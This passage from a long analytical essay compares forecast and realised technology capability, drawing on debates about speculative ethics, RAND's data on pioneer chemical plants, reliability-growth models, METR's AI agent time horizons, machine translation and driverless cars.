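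The reply is correct, but Vinsel still has a good point about evidence. A manufacturer's claims about what its product can do are weak evidence, because it would probably make the same claims if the product were worse. They remain weak evidence however many worried critics repeat them. A test by someone with nothing to sell is much better evidence, whether it supports a promise or a warning. Readers can therefore judge whether a warning is criti-hype by checking whether its author has any source for the machine's abilities other than the people selling it.

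### How the "if" disappears

An author can also lose sight of a technology's faults through their own reasoning. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a type of argument in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. The first half of a sentence presents a technology as possible, and the second half describes a consequence that needs attention now, as if the technology were certain to arrive.

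In his main example, he first accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing and become immortal, we would face the question of whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. In the shortened version he then gives, anyone who doubts that science will make people immortal "within some relevant period of time" shares the guilt for a murder.

In the original statement, the "if" applies to the success of the research. Someone who thinks the chance of success is one in a thousand can accept the whole sentence, because it makes no claim about how likely success is. In the shortened version, the "if" applies to the listener's opinion instead. The listener must either believe that the research will succeed or be blamed for doubting it, and the sentence no longer allows for a one-in-a-thousand chance. The shortened version is also more forceful because it replaces "ever" with a relevant period of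 time and treats the question of murder, which the original left open, as settled.

Ignoring the probability of success can reverse a decision. Suppose a research programme has a one in a thousand chance of working, and would save a million lives if it did. On average, it would save 1,000 lives. The same money could pay for clinics that have an even chance of saving 10,000 people, or 5,000 on average. The clinics would save five times as many lives on average, but someone who compares only what each option would do if it succeeded will think the research is 100 times better.

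Nordmann wrote the sentence about murder himself, which weakens it as evidence that people argue this way. The nearest statement he quotes is from Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing. De Grey said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but he did not accuse doubters of anything. A US government brochure from 1999 is a better example. It asks readers to consider the claim that "nanobiology will enable people to live longer, healthier lives". The next two sentences treat that claim as fact. The first states that longer average lifetimes will mean more people on Earth, and the second asks how many more the Earth can sustain.

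Trends can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might be as fast as natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

The minutes don't define "a similar rate", and the forecast depends heavily on what it means. If the devices gained the same number of bits each year, they would reach about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or 22 letters. If they became 20 times faster every four years, they would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute, or roughly 180,000 letters. People speak at about 750 letters a minute, so the forecast could have been far too high or far too low. In 2023, researchers reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak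 into text at more than 60 words a minute. This was later than forecast and still slower than conversation, but much closer to the forecast than you would expect from Nordmann's scepticism.

Nordmann objects to only some conditional reasoning about the future. He contrasts these arguments with the debate about global warming, in which, he notes, nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. People first tried to establish whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any new invention.

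Nordmann is less convincing about AI. In an essay published in 2006, Bostrom wrote that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating two outcomes as equally likely merely because neither is certain. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, so his claim remained conditional. Nordmann called such a future "incredible", and AI has advanced so far since 2007 that his judgement now looks worse than Bostrom's. Nordmann is more convincing when he separates what the laws of nature allow from what people can actually build, because many authors do confuse the two.

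Philosophers sometimes deliberately imagine a technology without its faults. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, describes a typical thought experiment in which philosophers consider whether a surgeon should have to take a completely safe pill that removes tiredness. This may help them understand what surgeons owe their patients. But a medical college could not base its advice about modafinil, a real drug that keeps people awake, on the answer, because modafinil has side effects, works differently in different people and affects how much they need to sleep later. Maslen concludes that imagining idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations.

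Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the case against speculation in *Mind the gap revisited*, two years after Nordmann's first paper. According to Nanowerk's summary, they say ethicists tend to play along with the grand visions of a technology's supporters instead of asking critical questions. Vinsel later called a similar tendency criti-hype.

### Roache's defence of speculation

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that worrying about incredible futures wastes it. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008. As King and colleagues summarise her argument, some speculative possibilities could do great harm or great good, and we need ethical analysis to find out which to avoid and which to pursue. We therefore ought to think about future possibilities, including unlikely ones. If ethicists wait until a problem has arrived, they cannot influence which technologies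 scientists develop.

Roache gives several examples of people taking unlikely outcomes seriously. A search party will look for a child lost in a cave even if it is unlikely to find the child alive. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She also mentions that bacteria may become resistant to every antibiotic, which she describes as a future problem.

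King and colleagues are not persuaded by most of this. They reply that the lawsuit shows only that some people took the black hole seriously, not that they were right to. If any chance of catastrophe were enough to justify a ban, nobody could make a new chemical, since it might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. In response to the cave example, they imagine several children lost in different caves, with too few rescuers to search them all at once, and argue that the rescuers should start where they have the best chance. They also note that antibiotic resistance was already killing people when Roache wrote. One resistant bacterium reportedly raised deaths by 33 per cent in two recent influenza seasons.

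They also object that Roache's argument would require us to analyse every possible future to find out whether it matters, and because there are endless possible futures, we would never finish. But people can sort possibilities roughly before studying any of them in depth. A physicist can check whether a collider could plausibly make a dangerous black hole in much less time than a society would need to prepare for one.

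King and colleagues accept that some improbable outcomes are serious enough to deserve attention now, and Roache accepts that some are too unlikely to bother with. Roache's position depends on estimating how likely a remote danger is before deciding whether it deserves more effort than a present one. Nordmann accuses speculative writers of no longer making this estimate, which requires asking what could stop the imagined technology from working.

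Nordmann proposes examining the visions behind research that is already funded. This would keep ethicists close to real laboratory work, but it would miss dangers that are not part of anyone's plan. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes the related argument that speculation lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for good information about a technology's faults can also make them harder to correct. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is in wide use, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

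Despite the dilemma, governments can still control a technology late, as they did when they removed lead from petrol decades after it had become standard. But someone has to make the early decisions before the realised capability is known, and people who refuse to speculate are still making those decisions.

The Human Genome Project shows how this can go well. It spent 5 per cent of its budget on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge, including how employers and health insurers might use it. Collins's forecast for 2010 was wrong, yet King and colleagues think the early work was worthwhile because it helped people to write guidelines and laws in good time. A law that stops insurers from misusing genetic tests costs little if the tests turn out to be weak. Acting on the same forecast by training thousands of doctors for the medicine of 2010 would have cost much more.

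## How faults enter real systems and how they are removed

The Collingridge dilemma arises because people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, which is also how they find most of its faults. An engineer can check a drawing for every problem that someone has already thought of, but a working machine also has others.

### What a drawing cannot show

Before a company builds a chemical plant, its engineers use *balance equations* to calculate how much material and heat will flow into and out of each step. They choose the sizes of pumps, pipes and vessels from the results. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study for the American research institute RAND, describe a plant with ten steps, one of them new. The engineers can take nearly all the flows from older plants if the new step comes last, but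 if it comes first, they have to assume what will come out of it. Any error then carries into their calculations for the other nine steps, so even a proven pump may be the wrong size.

Conditions also vary more in a plant than in a laboratory. A chemist can test a reaction with pure ingredients, but a plant uses whatever the mine or oil well supplies, and trace impurities can build up as material circulates for months. Short trials miss slow processes, such as wear in grinding parts and the corrosion that troubled Rickover. Operators also introduce faults, because people who have never run such a plant write their instructions, and the operators have to improvise when the instructions don't fit.

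After a failure, the cause often looks obvious. Merrow and colleagues give typical remarks, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." But the person who knew may not have been consulted, or may have given fifty other warnings about problems that never occurred.

Companies start a new plant gradually. Operators first run the equipment with air or water and repair whatever breaks. They then bring it to its working temperature and pressure, and finally add the real materials. Design errors rarely delay construction, since a badly designed reactor is no harder to weld than a good one. Operators usually discover these errors during start-up, after the owner has paid for the whole plant.

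Engineers do find some problems earlier, and the solutions nearly always cost money. They may have to add a unit to remove impurities, use a metal that resists corrosion, or install extra tanks to hold material during stoppages. In the RAND data, cost estimates averaged 78 per cent of the final cost, even after the researchers adjusted for unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

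### RAND's 44 plants

Merrow and colleagues collected confidential records from 34 companies on 44 plants in North America. Most of the plants were the first of their kind, and a few were standard plants included for comparison. The companies supplied output figures for 43 of the 44.

A plant's *design capacity* is what it should produce according to its design, which is close to what this report calls idealised capability. Companies usually planned on getting 85 to 95 per cent of it and allowed the rest for maintenance. In the first three months, output averaged only about 40 per cent of design capacity. Merrow and colleagues put the average at about 63 per cent in months seven to nine, with little improvement in the next three months. That is hard to reconcile with their average of 72 per cent for months seven to twelve, which several of their other figures support. Both averages are well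 below what the companies had planned.

In the second half-year, 22 of the 43 plants missed the usual minimum goal of 85 per cent of design capacity, and nearly a quarter produced half their design capacity or less. The owners of many of these worst plants later permanently lowered the plant's rated capacity. Most of them said they had lost money.

Large plants did no worse than small ones. The number of steps that were new to commercial use mattered much more, and its correlation with output was −0.67. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect one in which output falls as new steps increase.) The correlation between output and the share of a plant's cost spent on new technology was only −0.33, probably because a cheap step can stop a plant as easily as an expensive one. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of design capacity, and the others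 averaged 66 per cent.

The number of new links between proven steps did not help Merrow and colleagues predict a plant's output once they had allowed for other factors, though they had also expected such links to cause trouble. Their evidence that faults arise from interaction comes mainly from the balance equations. New plants worked better when engineers could take more of these equations from existing plants, with a correlation of 0.76.

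They combined the best four predictors into an equation:

*P* = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

*P* is output in months seven to twelve, as a percentage of design capacity. *N* is the number of new steps, and *B* is the percentage of balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants. *W* is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had with waste during development. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids and 0 if it handles liquids or gases. Solids plants averaged 49 per cent, against 84 per cent for the rest. Merrow and colleagues suspected that this was because engineers understood the behaviour of solids less well.

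Suppose a plant that makes liquid fuel from coal has three new steps, its engineers know half the balance equations from experience, and they rate the waste problems at 2. The new steps subtract 29.1 points, the balance equations add 16.5, the waste subtracts 8.2 and the coal subtracts 17.9. The result is 47 per cent of design capacity. A company that had budgeted for 90 per cent would have about half the fuel it expected to sell.

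Suppose the company builds a second, identical plant. None of its steps are new, and all the balance equations can come from the first plant. With the same coal and the same waste rating, the equation gives 93 per cent. Merrow and colleagues expected second plants to do much better, but only if the company waited for the first to run, passed on what it had learned, and resisted adding new "improvements".

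The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in output among the 43 plants, with a typical error of about 9 points. It would probably do less well on other plants, because the researchers chose its four predictors from about two dozen after seeing which fitted these 43. It also gives implausible results at the extremes, predicting 119 per cent for a liquids plant with no new steps, complete data and no waste problems, and slightly less than zero for a solids plant with five new steps, no data and the worst waste rating. Still, anyone could have estimated all four predictors before construction began, and RAND later published a guide to doing so, Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983). A planner could use the equation to set a capability discount for a similar plant, though not for a very different technology.

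### Chains and second chances

If a process fails whenever any one step fails, a few unreliable steps can make the whole process very unreliable. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with a probability *p* of success, and they fail independently. The probability of completing the task is *pⁿ*. With five steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the task succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time.

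Second chances change this dramatically. If the worker may try each step up to *r* times, a step fails only when all *r* tries fail, so the probability of completing the task becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)*ʳ*]*ⁿ*

With up to three tries, each step succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time and all five succeed 96 per cent of the time, although the chance of success on any single try is unchanged. Someone who used the first formula would badly underestimate how often a worker who checks and repeats each step completes the task.

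The second formula assumes that the worker notices every failure. If the worker notices only half of them and carries on after the others, the probability of completing the task falls from 96 to 55 per cent. The formula also assumes that a failed try does no lasting damage. A programmer can run a test again, but a reactor full of hardened material cannot be used again right away.

Tries must also be independent, and they often aren't. Someone who can't read Greek will not translate a letter written in Greek on the third attempt. If a worker has an 80 per cent success rate because they always succeed at four-fifths of the steps and always fail at the rest, trying again doesn't help, and the chance of completing five randomly chosen steps remains 33 per cent.

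AI agents, AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI testing organisation METR, describes how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

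Suppose an agent always passes a third of its tasks, always fails another third, and passes the remaining third half the time. It would pass 50 per cent of all the tasks on one try. Allowing three tries at each task would raise that to 62.5 per cent, because repetition helps only with the last third. If every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each try, the figure would be 87.5 per cent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of other METR data in which the agent passed every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

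### Reliability growth

Trying again gets a worker past a fault without removing it. Removing faults takes longer, and engineers call the resulting improvement *reliability growth*. In 1964, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published the best-known rule for how fast reliability grows. He had studied failure records for jet engines, aircraft generators and hydraulic equipment. For each machine, he divided the total failures so far by the total running hours. When he plotted this average failure rate against the hours, using logarithmic scales for both, the points fell close to a straight line.

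A straight line on such a graph is a power law:

*C* = *KT*^(−*α*)

*C* is the average failure rate up to time *T*, *K* depends on how unreliable the machine was at the start, and *α* measures how fast it improves. *α* is commonly between about 0.3 and 0.5 when engineers work hard to find and fix faults. If they only count failures and repair the machine to its old condition, *α* is zero.

Suppose a new machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours, and *α* is 0.4. It will have failed about 40 times by 1,000 hours and about 158 times by 10,000 hours. Its current failure rate is (1 − *α*) times the average rate, *C*, which is higher because it includes the early period when failures were more frequent. The machine fails about once every 17 hours at the 100-hour point, once every 42 hours at 1,000 hours, and once every 105 hours at 10,000 hours.

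Each tenfold increase in running time makes this machine about 2.5 times as reliable. To make it ten times as reliable, the engineers would need to run it about 316 times as long. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and once the engineers have fixed those, they must wait longer for the next fault to appear. Early successful repairs are therefore a poor reason to expect the last few faults to disappear soon.

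Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain faults that appear only after extensive use. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM studied faults in several of the company's large programs. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure on a single computer only once every 5,000 years on average. IBM found them because thousands of customers were running the programs at once. Adams doubted that fixing such faults in advance was worthwhile for most customers, since any change to a program can introduce a new fault.

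Duane's rule describes a pattern observed in many machines, but a machine need not follow it. A redesign can remove or add a whole family of faults at once. Planners also can't apply the rule to a machine that nobody has run, because they need some failures to estimate *K* and *α*.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, METR's main measure of an AI agent. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the time people need increases. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

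Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of human work. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

*S* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

*S* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

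If a long task consists of many small ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole, we would expect a constant failure rate. Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that the AI agents of the time seldom recovered from their mistakes. Under his model, an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

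The half-life model did fairly well in its first check. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, where the model predicted 19. The model fitted GPT-5 less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, where the model predicted 44.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted the data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

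*S* = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)*ᵏ*]

Here *λ* sets the scale, and *k* determines whether failure becomes more or less likely as the task continues. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to the half-life model, and when *k* is below 1, the risk falls with time. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. As AI models improved over the years, *λ* changed a great deal but *k* hardly changed.

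The choice of formula matters little near 50 per cent and a great deal at high reliability. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, the two formulas give these horizons:

| Required success rate | Half-life model | Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 per cent | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90 per cent | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

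Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows the true figure. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curves do not even establish that risk falls during a task. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5 per cent chance in each hour of an easy one, and that half the tasks are hard. It will pass 72.5 per cent of one-hour tasks, 35.3 per cent of seven-hour tasks and 33.4 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The apparent risk drops from 27.5 per cent in the first hour to 5.5 per cent in the eighth because nearly all the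 long tasks the agent passes are easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of data that the longer versions required. This is a problem for any simple chain model, since *pⁿ* assumes that *p* stays the same as *n* grows. The tasks were artificial, however, and the results may not hold for the largest models.

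### Task lengths in 2026

AI agents have improved so quickly that METR has trouble measuring them. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50 per cent horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

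On 20 November, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, METR had estimated the doubling time at seven months.

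The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

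A more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks have had clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, for example, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

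Employers see a similar gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

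Naam's ratios are rough, because he estimated the METR-style horizons from Epoch's index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness. But even if the true ratio were only five, someone who applied a benchmark horizon to office work would overestimate fivefold the length of the tasks agents can do there. A critic would be just as wrong to use the office figures to deny that agents can do a week's programming when the goal is clear.

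### Plants, software and AI models compared

The chemical plant is the slowest of the three to repair. Hess (1985) found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that companies typically took four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant. The company has to find the fault, design and buy new equipment, and shut the plant to install it. Merrow and colleagues thought that a plant still working badly after a year was unlikely to improve much without a large new investment.

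Building a better second plant is also slow. In the sample, planning took an average of 14 months, engineering 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. Some of these stages overlap, but the owner may still wait several years to learn whether a change worked. Companies also forgot what they had learned. Many kept no central records, or blamed each failure on unusual circumstances. Plants completed later in the period performed no better than earlier ones.

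A programmer can sometimes correct a fault in an afternoon and send the fix to a million computers that night. Finding the fault usually takes longer than fixing it, and the rare faults Adams described may go unnoticed for years. Users also delay installing updates, so a fault can remain on their computers long after the programmer has corrected it.

Nobody wrote the inner workings of an AI model line by line, so its developers usually cannot find and correct the line that caused a wrong answer. They can train the model further, add software that checks its work, or replace it with a new model. Replacing models raised the best 50 per cent horizon from about an hour in early 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. Under the half-life model, that means the failure rate per minute of human work fell about fortyfold. For engineers to get the same improvement by debugging a single machine that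 followed Duane's rule, with *α* at 0.4, the machine's total running time would have had to grow to about 10,000 times what it was at the start.

AI models reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50 per cent. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the 99 per cent horizon would reach today's 50 per cent horizon in about 22 months under the half-life model, and in about three years under the Weibull with *k* at 0.6. Both figures rest on the strong assumptions that the trend continues and that the formulas hold far from the data. A new AI model can also fail at something its predecessor did well, so its users have to test it again.

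A shortage of running time is unlikely to hold AI models back, because a popular model may do more work in a day than a chemical plant's operators do in the plant's lifetime. Whether anyone notices the failures matters more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can train a model on the result. A badly chosen research project is harder to notice than a stopped pump, because it may look reasonable for a year.

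## Predictions about computers, AI and robots compared with what arrived

Any forecast of a new machine includes a guess about how fast engineers will remove its faults, and forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated that speed. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than they predicted. Simon and Newell were right about what a computer could do but wrong about when, which is an *error of date*.

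An *error of reliability* is a mistake about how often a machine will work once it exists, or how much human help it will need. An *error of ultimate ability* is a mistake about whether any machine will ever do the task. People who promise perpetual motion make this second error, and so did the sceptics who thought nothing heavier than air could fly.

Planners need to know whether a predicted machine is late or impossible, because the preparations people made for it may still be useful if it is only late, but were wasted if it can never exist. Nobody can be sure which is true until the machine arrives.

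### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the printer soon produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three.

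The demonstration avoided most of what makes translation difficult. The organisers had chosen the sentences in advance, and no Russian word in the dictionary had more than two English equivalents. Expanding the system took much more than adding vocabulary. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible combinations if each word has two translations, and more than a million if each has four. A rule that picks the right meaning when the dictionary has 250 words may also stop working when it has 50,000, because many more words can appear next to the ambiguous one.

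By 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, had decided that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who has been looking for a toy box and finally finds it. Readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, since it would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge about the world. He correctly identified the missing knowledge, which explains Dostert's failure well, but he underestimated what programs could ever do. Today's language models, trained on far more text than an encyclopaedia holds, interpret the sentence correctly.

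In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, ALPAC, to advise the agencies funding this research. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and had "no immediate or predictable prospect" of becoming useful. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsors, who included the Defense Department and the CIA, had already been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years, although people often blame ALPAC for ending American funding.

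Hutchins (1996) reread the ALPAC report thirty years after its publication because people still knew its reputation but often forgot or misunderstood its contents. The main text is only 34 pages long and covers linguistics as well as translation. ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding research on language and tools to help human translators. It did not call machine translation impossible. Its conclusion was a much better forecast of the next decade or two than Dostert's.

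Useful systems appeared first where the language was narrow. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same few kinds of sentence. Google opened a free service for general text in 2006, about fifty years after Dostert's forecast of three to five years. Google switched the service to neural networks in 2016, which it said cut errors by an average of 60 per cent on simple, isolated sentences.

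Dostert was therefore wrong mainly about the date, but machine translation is still somewhat unreliable. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals that use machine translation for critical documents to have a qualified human translator check the result. A mistake that a tourist can accept in a menu would be dangerous in a consent form for surgery.

### Driverless cars

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected cars to be completely autonomous in about two years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Brooks has kept a list of 20 such forecasts by executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none of those had come true by January 2026,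 even late.

These forecasts mostly left out rare situations. Self-driving cars could follow a motorway decades ago, but city streets produce a great many situations that are each rare. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

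Because fatal crashes are rare, it also takes a long time to find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it caused deaths no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Executives who promised safe cars in two years could not have collected this evidence in that time.

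Some faults appear only when many driverless cars meet the same rare situation at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but also to ask a human for confirmation in some cases. This precaution had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent requests faster than Waymo's staff could answer them. Cars blocked junctions while they waited for replies, and Waymo suspended the service.

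Other situations require understanding that a human driver takes for granted. In November 2025 a lorry was delivering a pallet to Brooks's house on a steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way three times because he thought it had not detected the delivery driver. He believes any human would have turned round after seeing that the lorry was staying put. The car eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote worker told it to.

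Driverless taxis have nevertheless become an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities in early September 2026, while Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the number at 15. Stumpf also reports a fleet of about 4,000 cars and more than half a million paid rides a week. Figures from the California regulator show 1.53 million driverless rides in that state in September. They also show an inefficiency that the imagined taxi lacked, since Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

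Waymo's safety record is very good. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although that calculation assumes no deaths and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. About three crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had on comparable streets. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent fewer, at about 180 compared with an expected 1,020 or so. The company counts these crashes regardless of who was to blame. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, probably because even a perfect driver can be hit from behind.

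Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study found similar ones. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

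The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but its figure covers only crashes with injuries, includes later years, and adjusts the human crash rate to match the streets where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) builds a human benchmark of this kind from police reports and mileage records. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, so its results don't show how safe its cars are on high-speed roads. The company withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

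The cars still depend on people. According to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Waymo relies on three groups of helpers while its cars are on the road. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers, whom Waymo pays around $20 for a small job, shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks repeats a belief that cars need remote help every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure, and it may have changed as the fleet has grown.

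The executives were therefore wrong about both the date and the reliability. Ford's target of 2021 was only a few years too early for a driverless taxi in a large city, though Ford never built one. But the executives expected to save the driver's wages without losing anything else the driver did. A human taxi driver also closes doors, finds a way round a lorry and apologises for stopping in the wrong place, and Waymo has to pay other people to do much of this.

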